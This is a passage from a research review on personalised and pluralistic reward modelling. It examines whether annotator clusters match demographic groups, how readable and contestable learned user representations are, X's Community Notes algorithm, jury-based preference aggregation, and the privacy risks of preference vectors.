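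To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts, including some the researchers had selected to represent opposite values. Most of these contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of people's scores.

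Some of the variation among people may be due to chance. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about seven for each of the two contrasts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score of someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Correlating people's scores on one half of their prompts with their scores on the other half would show how much of the variation persists. The finding about the models does not depend on how much of the variation among people is chance. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from one model, as developers commonly do for annotators to compare, the set included a traditional response only 15 per cent of the time on average.

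PRISM has the same problem, although its responses come from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of adapting a language model to each of the four values, and all four performed poorly with PRISM's responses. The methods did much better when the researchers asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". This prompt raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used the approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. More than 2,500 of its response sets have judgements from at least ten people each, so researchers can compare many annotators on the same material, which EXIST does not allow.

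How often each option appears in the comparisons can affect the results even when no option is missing. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys and calculated how a Borda count would rank the possible answers. For 306 questions, they could change the ranking just by varying how often each answer appeared, and for 136 of these a different answer came first.

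Developers who ask a language model for diverse values also influence which types a preference model can find. Which values count as diverse depends on the language model, and Zhang and colleagues judged the results by two contrasts that earlier researchers drew from the World Values Survey. If all four responses were equally confident, an annotator who cares most about whether an answer admits uncertainty would have to choose on other grounds.

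## Whether learned clusters match demographic groups

A cluster that a model learns from people's choices could match a demographic group. To find out, researchers need to measure how well demographics predict individual choices and test whether clusters formed without demographic labels match demographic groups.

If clusters predict choices well and demographic labels predict them badly, the clusters cannot be demographic groups, because if they were, the labels would predict equally well. But even when demographics predict choices, the clusters need not match them. In the Pell Grant example, demographics predicted who wanted to hear about the grant, yet a two-type model divided people by how long they liked answers to be.

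### Group averages and individual choices

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. Suppose that half of a population are women, and that 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men prefer the shorter of two answers. A developer who guesses each person's preference from their gender is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they ignore it. Gender explains only 4 per cent of the variance in choices, since each group's rate differs from the overall average by 0.1 and 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04. The 20-point gap matters a great deal when comparing the groups, but gender is still a poor guide to any one person's choice.

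*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, by Matthias Orlikowski and three co-authors, tests whether demographic information improves a model's predictions about annotators when the model has already learned from their earlier labels. In the data, 5,002 Americans each judged whether about 22 online comments were toxic. The baseline model has a separate output layer for each annotator, and the demographic version adds a layer for their gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version has the same extra layers but assigns annotators to groups at random, which separates the effect of demographic information from the effect of making the model larger.

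Demographics made no significant difference for any of the four attributes. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 with the baseline, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. This is good evidence that a label adds little once a developer has someone's own judgements. Labels could still be useful for a newcomer, and the researchers accept that group averages can serve as a starting estimate. They also expect labels to help more when the comments are about the groups in the model. That would fit the results of Gupta and colleagues, who found that annotators' race improved a model that also received the group each post targeted.

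Findings since then have been mixed. Sorensen and colleagues cite *Beyond Demographics*, a 2025 study that Orlikowski also led, as evidence that demographics may not correlate with subjective judgements, while other researchers have reported gains for particular attributes. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the conflict comes from how researchers score the predictions. The study used three datasets of offensiveness judgements to compare language models that saw only a text with models that also saw an annotator's demographic profile. For individual annotators, profiles hardly changed the accuracy of prompted models (from 0.587 to 0.589) and slightly lowered that of trained ones (from 0.583 to 0.580). But when the researchers compared the average prediction for each text with the share of annotators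 who found it offensive, profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132 for prompted models and from 0.120 to 0.095 for trained ones.

Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each judgement into a baseline for the text, a shift due to the annotator's demographic profile, and a remainder specific to that annotator. If the remainders are independent with variance σ², averaging over n annotators reduces their variance to σ²/n but does not remove the demographic shifts. The chatbot conversations in DICES have 81 judgements each, so averaging removes almost 99 per cent of that variance. The shifts are small. No single attribute explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation among people who judged the same text in D3CODE, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN or 1.7 per cent in DICES. By the arithmetic above, 6.2 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points between two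 equal groups on an evenly divided text, and 1.7 per cent to a gap of 13 points.

The improvement in the averages is weaker evidence than those percentages, which come from human labels alone, because a model's average can improve just from varying its answers. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its average is near 0 or 1. If 40 per cent of annotators find a text offensive, a unanimous "no" has a squared error of 0.16. Answering "yes" for an arbitrary 20 per cent would reduce the error to 0.04, even if the model picked the wrong people. Profiles also improved the models' estimates of the baseline, which should not depend on who the annotator is. Some of the gain still seems to reflect real group differences. The researchers report that models predicted demographic shifts better when they first reasoned about how the profile might matter,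 and rarely produced informative shifts when they received the profile without this step.

### Personalising a chatbot from demographics or from choices

Rating offensiveness differs from choosing between a chatbot's answers. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model, and the second was trained with DPO on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants. The third was personalised by learning each participant's weighting of a shared set of components, much as PAL and LoRe do. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. For about half of the participants, this description contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. For the others, it also summarised the preferences they had expressed in the original study.

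Participants rated personalised training 65 out of 100 on average, the prompt with preferences 59, and the prompt with demographics alone 52. The unmodified model scored about 59, judging by its estimated gap of 5.8 points from personalised training. Adding only demographics to the prompt therefore seems to have been worse than not personalising at all.

The prompted models' shorter replies complicate this result. Their opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the trained ones, and each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse in participants' choices and rankings. The researchers also used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. They call the differences between their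 prompting conditions minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-point gap.

Personalised training beat training on pooled choices by only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared. The researchers suggest that the individual vectors capture preferences that "do not align with demographic categories". The ratings cannot establish this, because a written prompt and a trained vector differ in many ways besides the information they contain about the person. Comparing participants' learned weights with their demographic profiles would test the suggestion directly.

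The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using their demographics and their own description of their values and preferences. Given the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40 per cent of the time. Chance would give 25 per cent, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Across all participants, however, estimates of each model's popularity based on GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.99 with estimates based on participants' rankings. This resembles the contrast between individuals and populations that Wang and colleagues found, though a simulator without any profiles might also have recovered the overall order.

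### How much a description of a person adds

The value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because the same method measures the information in demographics, in past ratings and in learned clusters. For each kind of description g, the researchers trained a language model to predict people's ratings from it, then tested the model on people outside the training data. The usable information in the description is

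I(g) = H(no description) − H(g),

where H is the average of −ln(the probability that the model gives to a person's actual rating). The unit is the nat. If the model gives every actual rating a probability of 0.5 without a description and 0.6 with one, the description supplies ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 nats. The measure counts only what this model can extract, so a description that fully determined someone's ratings would still score zero if the model could not interpret it.

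Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets. OpinionQA is an American opinion survey with about 10,000 respondents, and DICES has 160 raters. The third dataset contains judgements of hateful comments, from the same collection that Orlikowski and his co-authors used. PRISM contains chat preferences, and a study of deliberation in Britain provided opinions from 259 people. The sixth dataset, ValuePrism, contains moral judgements whose "raters" are values, rights and duties rather than people, so it has no demographics.

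To choose clusters from their 100 candidate profiles, the researchers calculated each profile's prediction loss for each person. The algorithm started with a small set of profiles and assigned each person to the one with the lowest loss. It then replaced profiles one at a time with candidates that reduced the overall loss, stopping when no replacement helped. The researchers assigned each new person to the profile that best predicted some of their ratings, then tested its predictions on the rest. Unlike many clustering methods, this one does not require people to have rated the same items.

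Suppose profile A has a loss of 10 for two people and 20 for two others, profile B has the reverse, and profile C has a loss of 13 for all four. If the algorithm may keep only one profile, it picks C, which has a total loss of 52, compared with 60 for A or B. If it may keep two and starts with A and C, the total is 46, and replacing C with B reduces it to 40, so the algorithm drops the compromise profile once the researchers allow a second cluster.

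The table gives the usable information in nats for the three larger datasets with demographics.

| Description of the person | OpinionQA | Hateful comments | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attribute | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
| All demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Two clusters | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.064 |
| Four clusters | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.093 |
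| Eight clusters | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Own value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Own profile and all demographics | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| Own past ratings | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

### Political clusters in one dataset and none in another

In OpinionQA, the two clusters largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of self-described liberals, although the algorithm never received anyone's ideology. The paper's text gives the share of information these clusters preserved as 51 per cent, but its detailed results give 56 per cent.

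The rows for profiles and demographics show roughly how much the two overlap. If they shared no information, using both should supply about 0.128 + 0.117 = 0.245 nats. The model obtained only 0.158 nats from both, which suggests that demographics also provide 0.087 nats, or about three-quarters, of the information in a value profile. The estimate is rough because the model may not have used everything in the combined description.

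The clusters match people's politics, not their demographics in general. On OpinionQA, ideology supplied 0.091 nats, party 0.069 and religion 0.022, but race only 0.004 and sex and income 0.002 each. Surveys record ideology as a demographic variable, but asking someone whether she is conservative is much like asking another opinion question. The result is strong evidence that clusters can reveal people's politics, but not that they reproduce racial groups or genders.

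In DICES, going from two clusters to four raised the share of information preserved from 60 to 88 per cent, while all five demographic attributes together supplied almost none. The four clusters had similar mixes of gender, age, race, education and country. With 160 people, an average cluster of 40 could differ from the whole sample by about 16 points in its share of women by chance, so the comparison would miss moderate differences. But Wang and colleagues, using a method without clusters, also found that demographics explained very little of the variation in DICES. These raters seem to differ mainly in how readily they call a conversation toxic, which varies within every demographic group.

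For the hateful comments, neither demographics nor a few clusters predicted much. The most informative attribute was the importance of religion, which Orlikowski and his co-authors did not test. The model did worse when it received all the demographics together, perhaps because the irrelevant ones added noise.

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profile clusters predict ratings better than the best demographic grouping, but this holds only when each demographic attribute is used alone. On OpinionQA, all the demographic attributes together supplied slightly more information than eight clusters did. The comparison also favours clusters, because the algorithm assigns people to clusters using their own ratings and picks the profiles that predict ratings best.

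### Chat preferences

PRISM is the closest of the six datasets to reward modelling, but its results are too noisy to show whether clusters match demographics. The model had to predict which of a participant's two highest-rated responses she preferred. Guessing gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the model achieved 0.684 without a description of the person. Describing her by her past choices reduced the loss to 0.676, by her demographics to 0.679 and by a value profile to 0.665, with margins of error of about 0.006 to 0.008. These margins are too large to rank the three descriptions with confidence.

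Reporting the results as percentages makes the problem worse. Past choices supplied only 0.009 nats of information, so small errors produce large swings in the percentages. In the detailed results, two clusters preserve 131 per cent of the information and eight clusters preserve 5 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that the PRISM results are noisier and base their main conclusions on the larger datasets. PRISM may have too few comparisons per person, which was also a problem for PAL and VPL.

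### Preferences about hiring algorithms

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, compared clusters with demographics. They asked 837 American crowdworkers to imagine a job-matching website and choose between two algorithms twenty times. Each time, participants saw ten applicants' race and expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and what each algorithm predicted. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to seven measures, four of accuracy and three of fairness, and then used k-means to group participants by these weights.

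There were two large clusters, of 377 and 368 people, and three small ones, of 41, 29 and 22. People in the large clusters had no strong views on fairness. Those in one favoured specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the algorithm correctly rejects, and those in the other favoured precision, the share of predicted hires who were actually hired. People in the small clusters had stronger preferences about fairness, though not all in the same direction.

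Yokota and Nakao measured the association between an attribute and a cluster by lift, which is the attribute's share in the cluster divided by its share in the whole sample. A lift of 1 means no association. In the two large clusters, which contained 89 per cent of participants, every lift was between 0.84 and 1.08. The small clusters differed more from the sample. People with over five years of programming experience made up 56 per cent of the cluster of 41 participants, compared with 35 per cent of the sample, a lift of 1.6. In the cluster of 22 participants, 64 per cent had high incomes, compared with 33 per cent of the sample, a lift of 1.9.

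Lift does not measure statistical significance, and some of these figures are based on very few people. The cluster of 29 had a lift of 1.9 for non-white participants because it contained six of them, when about three would be expected. Chance would produce six or more in roughly one such cluster in eleven. The income result is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce it about 0.3 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but eight attributes and five clusters give forty comparisons in which such a result could appear.

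The lack of association in the large clusters is also uncertain, because their division may be partly an artefact. Precision and specificity both rise when an algorithm makes fewer wrong recommendations, so it is hard to estimate their separate weights from twenty choices. An error that makes one weight too high will tend to make the other too low. People who chose nearly at random could then fall into two clusters of similar size with opposite preferences, and there would be no reason to expect those clusters to match demographic groups. The sample was also unusual, because 95 per cent of participants said they had developed a machine-learning model.

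### Combinations of attributes

Most of these comparisons test one demographic attribute at a time, so they can miss a match between a cluster and a combination of attributes. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant link between demographics and their clusters of sexism annotators, but they could have missed such a match too if each test covered only one attribute.

Suppose 1,000 annotators include 250 young women, 250 older women, 250 young men and 250 older men. Type 1 contains 80 per cent of the young women and older men, and 20 per cent of everyone else. Half of its 500 members are women and half are young, exactly as in the whole population. Separate tests for gender and age would find no association with membership, however many annotators the developer recruited. Yet young women are four times as likely as young men to belong to type 1. McCall's wage data for Dallas and Detroit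 contain a milder version of this pattern.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* suggests that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man means something different depending on a person's education. The paper does not test combinations of attributes, which would be difficult even with its large sample. Two genders, five age bands, eight levels of education and three sexual orientations would make 240 groups, with about 21 annotators in each on average and far fewer in many. Testing every group separately would also produce about 12 false positives at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

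A better approach is to predict each person's cluster from all the attributes together, using a model that can learn interactions between them, and to test it on people it has not seen. If the model does no better than always guessing the largest cluster, the clusters do not follow any combination of attributes that it could learn from that sample. Sorensen and colleagues did something similar when they predicted ratings from all demographics at once. In DICES, the demographics gave almost no information about the ratings, which is evidence against the clusters matching a combination of attributes. But half of the 160 raters were in the test set, and a model could hardly learn how five attributes interact from the remaining 80.

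### When a cluster acts as a proxy

A cluster is a proxy for a demographic group if knowing someone's cluster helps to predict their group. The evidence suggests that this depends largely on what people are judging. Clusters based on answers to political questions can predict ideology almost as well as asking people about it directly. A chatbot that adapts to users' choices between answers about abortion or immigration will probably learn their politics too, even if its developer doesn't collect that information. Clusters based on a general tolerance for rude language do not necessarily predict gender or country. The same may be true of clusters based on preferences for short or long answers, but the studies here do not test that.

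Cluster membership can also predict a demographic trait much better than the trait predicts membership. In the job-matching study, 14 of the 22 people in the smallest cluster had high incomes, but they were only 5 per cent of the 274 high-income participants. An audit by income would therefore barely detect poor service to the cluster, even though most of the people affected would have high incomes.

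Clusters that are nearly useless for guessing an individual's group can still lead to unequal service between groups. Suppose there are two types of equal size, with women making up 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. Guessing someone's gender from their type would be wrong four times in ten. If the type with fewer women gets answers that are 10 points worse, men lose 6 points on average and women lose 4. With millions of users, that gap would be systematic. A match this weak may therefore be acceptable to a developer worried about privacy but not to one worried about unequal service.

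Researchers could settle much of this for chat preferences with existing data. They could cluster PRISM participants by their choices and try to predict the clusters from all the recorded attributes. But with only a few choices about each topic, the clusters might be too unstable for a failed prediction to mean much. Community Alignment has more varied responses and may be a better place to start, if its annotators judged enough of the same material and recorded enough about themselves.

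## Whether people can inspect and contest a learned type

When a model makes a wrong inference about a user and gives her unsuitable answers as a result, she can object only if she can see, understand and change what it has recorded about her. If she cannot, an auditor may still be able to show that the system serves people like her badly. The table compares demographic labels with four alternatives on these points.

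| Representation | What an outsider can read from it | What the person can see and correct | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | Which group the record puts her in | The record, but not the preferences that the model attaches to it | Outputs with the label changed |
| Mixture component | Little, until someone examines what its members chose | Her type, if the developer discloses and describes it | Outputs for each type, within one fitted model |
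| Continuous vector | Almost nothing from the numbers alone | The numbers, without knowing which to change | Outputs as the vector moves, with no obvious set of cases to compare |
| Score distribution | How contested a response is | Nothing, because it holds no record of her | Which responses a decision rule favours; effects on groups only with outside labels |
| Written profile | A description in ordinary language | The text, which she can edit | Predictions before and after a change of wording |

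A model can infer the wrong preference from a label that is readable and accurate. In the earlier example, women split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses, and a model conditioned on gender applied the majority's preference to all of them. A woman in the minority can check her record and find that it correctly calls her a woman. The right to correct that record does not help her, because the error is in the preference the model attaches to the label.

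The numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning. If a developer using VPL reversed the sign of one coordinate for everyone and adjusted the networks to match, every score would stay the same, and so would the training penalty, because the prior is symmetric around zero. To interpret a value of +1.3, a developer has to examine how the decoder uses it, and a second training run may use it differently. Mixture components are easier to interpret because there are only a few of them, and a developer can read the responses that each type's reward function scores highest. A score distribution describes only responses, so it cannot misdescribe a person.

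### Whether the words in a profile mean what they say

A written profile is useful to the person it describes only if the model responds to its words in their ordinary sense. Someone who changes "prefers blunt answers" to "prefers tactful answers" should get more tactful answers. Sorensen and colleagues tried to ensure this by training only the model that predicts ratings from a profile and leaving the model that writes the profiles unchanged. If they had trained both together, the two models could have learned to use "values honesty" to mean "prefers short answers".

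They also tested whether an observer could match profiles to predictions. For each question, they computed predictions from 100 profiles and took the two profiles whose predictions differed most. The observer saw both profiles and both predictions and had to pair them. For a question about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile put the collective good above individual needs and the other expressed a strong belief in individual liberty. One prediction gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent, and the other gave "immoral" 94 per cent. Guessing would succeed half the time, but the observer succeeded 96 per cent of the time on hateful comments, 95 per cent on both OpinionQA and DICES, and 80 per cent on PRISM, the dataset of chat preferences.

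However, the observer was Gemini, a Google language model that had also written the profiles, and people might read the same words differently. The test also used the pair with the greatest contrast on each question, so smaller differences between profiles are probably harder to follow. Even with this advantage, Gemini was wrong one time in five on PRISM, the dataset closest to reward modelling. The test measured only whether predictions followed from the profiles, so a set of profiles that misdescribed everybody could still get a perfect score.

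Checking whether a profile fits the person is harder, because several values can explain the same ratings. An annotator who marks down crude jokes may dislike swearing, or she may worry about the people the jokes mock. Both profiles would fit her past ratings, but they would predict different ratings for a polite joke at a minority's expense. The model may pick either. If the annotator could read her profile, she could correct a wrong guess in a sentence. With a vector, she would have to make more choices and hope that the system drew the right conclusion. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may do worse for people whose values are hard to put into words, and they tested profiles only in English.

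Value profiles carried less information than people's own past ratings, so a developer who replaces the ratings with a profile gets less accurate predictions but a record that people can understand.

### Putting names to the features of preference data

Other researchers keep the numbers but try to name what each number measures. Each name describes a difference between responses, such as whether one uses bullet points, and the model then learns how much weight annotators give to that difference.

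*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies principal component analysis to the differences between chosen and rejected responses, much as P3L does. Each direction becomes a separate reward function, or head. A base model with 2 billion parameters yields 2,048 heads. The researchers scored the first 100 on benchmarks whose creators had already sorted the questions into categories, rather than examining the heads by hand. Head 9 chose the better response for 96 per cent of humour questions and 80 per cent of user-friendliness questions, the best result in both categories. Head 12 did best on storytelling and linguistic creativity.

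This is weak evidence of what a head means. A head that leads in two categories could be named after either, and neither name may fit. In another experiment by Luo and colleagues with the same base model, a weighted combination of 100 random directions scored 91 per cent on humour, compared with 98 per cent for a combination of their heads. High accuracy on humour therefore doesn't require a direction that specifically represents humour. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not control what each head means and that a head could capture harmful preferences.

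A language model can also propose names after reading examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each input with a few active features out of a larger set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe these features because there were too many for people to interpret. GPT-4o read texts that activated a given feature and wrote a description of it, such as ethical considerations, including privacy and respect.

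Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, checked the names they gave to learned features more thoroughly. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses in each of seven preference datasets. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for any one pair. GPT-5 named each feature by describing how the responses differed in five pairs where the feature was strongly active. A smaller version of GPT-5 then used the name to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs showed the feature more. The researchers kept a name only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's actual values.

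On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 of 32 when Movva and colleagues used principal components instead. Those components came from a general text-embedding model, so the result does not directly apply to the heads of Luo and colleagues, but it is a reason to doubt that principal components are readable by default. Even a weak correlation is enough to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.19 would be significant, although the name would then account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the feature. The average correlation for the autoencoder's features was 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and advise developers to read the underlying examples.

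The researchers also compared the features with explanations that some annotators in Community Alignment had written for their preferences. A language model judged that 60 per cent of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair of responses. It still found a match for 33 per cent when the researchers substituted inactive features at random, so a good share of the matches may be coincidental, though the difference is large. Three outside machine-learning researchers then reviewed the 47 features that significantly predicted preferences in five of the datasets, and rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Experts can therefore understand the features' names, but this review did not test whether the annotators would recognise themselves in them.

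A feature's name can describe responses accurately but mislead a developer about the people who judged them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate among annotators by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the responses had raised sustainability where it had little to do with the question. They had computed their features from the responses without the prompts, so the features could not easily capture this. From the name alone, a developer could conclude that the annotators don't care about the environment, although 75 per cent of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

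Readable features give developers more control. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between annotators and found that the most divisive one was a preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. They then personalised a model on that feature alone. A developer could use this approach to let users choose their formatting without also giving them answers that match their politics. The gain was small, at most 1.1 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy after 16 conversations with each annotator, and the researchers accept that methods people cannot interpret may predict better.

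A developer can use the same control to overrule annotators. In data from Chatbot Arena, visitors strongly preferred answers that complied with a request over refusals, even when the compliant answer was toxic. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, and accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 9 to 46 per cent. Few people would object to that correction, but the visitors had no say in it, and a developer could reverse any other named preference just as easily.

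A readable summary can also be incomplete, and readers cannot tell from the summary what it leaves out. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, partly to help people detect annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that this method missed the visitors' dislike of refusals. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend asking people whether a component's name fits, and also checking that the component reappears when the data are resampled and predicts answers to new questions.

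### Community Notes, a public system with an unnamed axis

The social network X uses a latent-variable model in its Community Notes system to decide which notes millions of people see under posts. Volunteers write the notes to add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system infers people's viewpoints by linking each person's ratings, without demographic labels, much as PAL and LoRe do, but it is not a reward model because it isn't used to train a language model.

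*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core formula. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is the helpfulness of the note. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a hidden axis by the note's position, and is positive when both are on the same side of zero. Training finds the values that best reproduce the recorded ratings, with penalties that keep all of them small. The penalty on iᵤ and iₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on the positions, so the model tends to explain a rating by shared viewpoint before it credits the note. A note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40.

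Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and 90 of them are at −1 on the axis and 10 at +1. Everyone at −1 rates a note as helpful (1) and everyone at +1 rates it as unhelpful (0). The note's average rating is 0.9. Ignoring the penalties, the model fits these ratings exactly when the note has a position of −0.5 and a helpfulness of zero, so X would not publish it. If 90 per cent of the raters on each side had found the note helpful, its position would be zero and its helpfulness 0.4, just enough for publication.

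Nothing in the formula makes the axis political, and outsiders have described it in different ways. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) calls it an ideology axis. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a note's position as its slant along the most salient dimension of disagreement, which need not be left versus right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refers to viewpoints and to two "camps" on either side of zero. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) fitted 200 dimensions instead of one and found two peaks in the similarity scores of 78 million pairs of raters who had rated notes in common. Two camps whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the other side would produce this pattern, but it does not show what either camp believes.

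Where zero falls on the axis is a more serious problem, because a note's helpfulness depends on it. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) points out that one can shift the axis without changing any predicted rating. If every rater's position falls by γ and every note's helpfulness rises by γ × fₙ, where fₙ is the note's position, the two changes cancel. Suppose note A has a position of −0.4 and a helpfulness of 0.45, and note B has a position of +0.4 and a helpfulness of 0.30. X would publish only A. With a shift of γ = 0.4, A's helpfulness becomes 0.29 and B's becomes 0.46, so X would publish only B, although the predicted ratings are the same.

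The ratings therefore do not determine which note is better. The penalties select one solution, and they tend to place zero near the average rater. If many new contributors joined from one side, the neutral point could move towards them. Readers told that a note has support from both sides would not guess that where the middle lies depends partly on penalties chosen for statistical convenience.

X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can investigate such problems. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that anyone can use these to reproduce the algorithm's decisions. An auditor could also change the threshold, add dimensions or remove a group of raters and see which notes would then appear. In this respect, Community Notes is easier to contest than a chatbot with well-named types and private data, even though its one axis has no agreed name.

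Reproducing the decisions has become harder as the system has grown. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X still uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data increase. It now combines the core model with models for particular topics and groups of contributors, requires a note's position to be within 0.5 of zero, and filters out some raters. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reran only the core model, so its results cover only part of the process that decides whether a note appears.

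### A jury whose votes anyone can check

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment makes visible another part of the process, the step that combines people's preferences into one decision. The democratic element is that a jury of reward models votes on a language model's proposed responses. The jurors are not elected. They were drawn at random in the trial, and the mixed jury had equal numbers from each period.

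The trial repeated each vote with 200 different juries of 30 simulated jurors. Freedman compared the Borda count with three other voting rules. Plurality counts first choices. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the weakest response and transfers its votes, and Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. With jurors from three centuries, the rules agreed on one question out of three. When asked about gender equality, the mixed juries most often chose one response under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and another under the Borda count and Copeland's method.

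The result depended on which jurors were drawn as well as on the voting rule. On the question about marriage, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting won with only 41 per cent of the mixed juries, so most juries of 30 chose a different response. Training an ordinary reward model on pooled choices involves the same kind of decision, but nobody notices it. With a jury, an auditor can see how each juror ranked the responses, repeat the count under another rule, and check whether a different jury would have changed the answer.

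The auditor would find it harder to learn why a juror voted as it did. In the trial, each juror's weights applied to six moral concerns that Freedman had taken from a psychological questionnaire, so a high weight on purity was easy to understand. A working system would learn its basis rewards from choices, and Freedman acknowledges that these are not inherently interpretable. The votes are also predictions of what each annotator would choose. After 20 comparisons from each simulated annotator, the fitted jurors ordered between 86 and 91 per cent of pairs of responses as the annotators would have. A real annotator could correct the wrong predictions only if someone showed her the votes cast on her behalf.

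Freedman also proposes replacing jurors regularly. At each step the developer recruits new annotators and drops everyone recruited ω or more steps ago. If the population's values move by at most δ per step, the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

The last term measures how out of date the jury is. With a drift of 0.1 a year and a five-year window, it is at most 0.2. A shorter window would reduce it but leave fewer jurors and so increase the sampling error. The sampling term shrinks with the size of the jury only if the annotators are a random sample of the population, which volunteers on a crowdwork site are not. The bound also covers only values that the original basis rewards can express, so it could be small even if the jury missed a concern that nobody had when the developer trained those rewards. Freedman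 warns that without transparency or public input on such choices, an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative outcomes.

### Whether a preference vector reveals sensitive traits

Making a profile easier to inspect can expose the person it describes. Sorensen and colleagues note that people may not want others to see their underlying values, and that a profile is only a guess. Some of the descriptions their method produced for groups of OpinionQA respondents were openly political, such as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". People who write their own profiles can decide what to disclose.

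A casual reader cannot see a person's trait in their vector, but someone who has the vectors and recorded traits of a few hundred other people can train a classifier to predict the trait from the vector and then apply it to everyone else. A developer who never collected the trait could not easily tell how well this works on her own users.

Preferences that each reveal little about a person can reveal a lot together. Suppose two political groups are the same size, and on each of 21 questions 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other prefer the first answer. Guessing someone's group from one answer is right 60 per cent of the time, while guessing from the majority of all 21 is right 83 per cent of the time if the answers are independent within each group. Real choices overlap in what they measure, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a vector that predicts many choices well will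 contain much of the information in them.

How much a learned type reveals about a person's group depends on what people judged, as the contrast between the clusters in OpinionQA and DICES showed. For chat preferences, Movva and colleagues report that some features in Community Alignment matter more to annotators from particular countries, genders or political groups. Such differences make it possible to draw inferences about group membership, though a real difference can still be too small to identify any one person's group.

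The public Community Notes data link each contributor's ratings, and outsiders need those links to reproduce the system's decisions. Anyone who can rerun the algorithm can therefore also compute each contributor's position on an axis that several researchers read as political. X could protect contributors by withholding these links, but outsiders could then no longer check the system.

Developers can limit what they store. For example, a system that personalises only on a preference for paragraphs over lists does not need to estimate anyone's politics. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that assigning people to shared profiles may also ease the privacy concerns that individual profiles raise. Assigning someone to one of eight clusters discloses at most three bits of information, and with two clusters the maximum is one bit. But one bit is enough to disclose a political leaning, and the two clusters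 in OpinionQA largely divided people by their politics.
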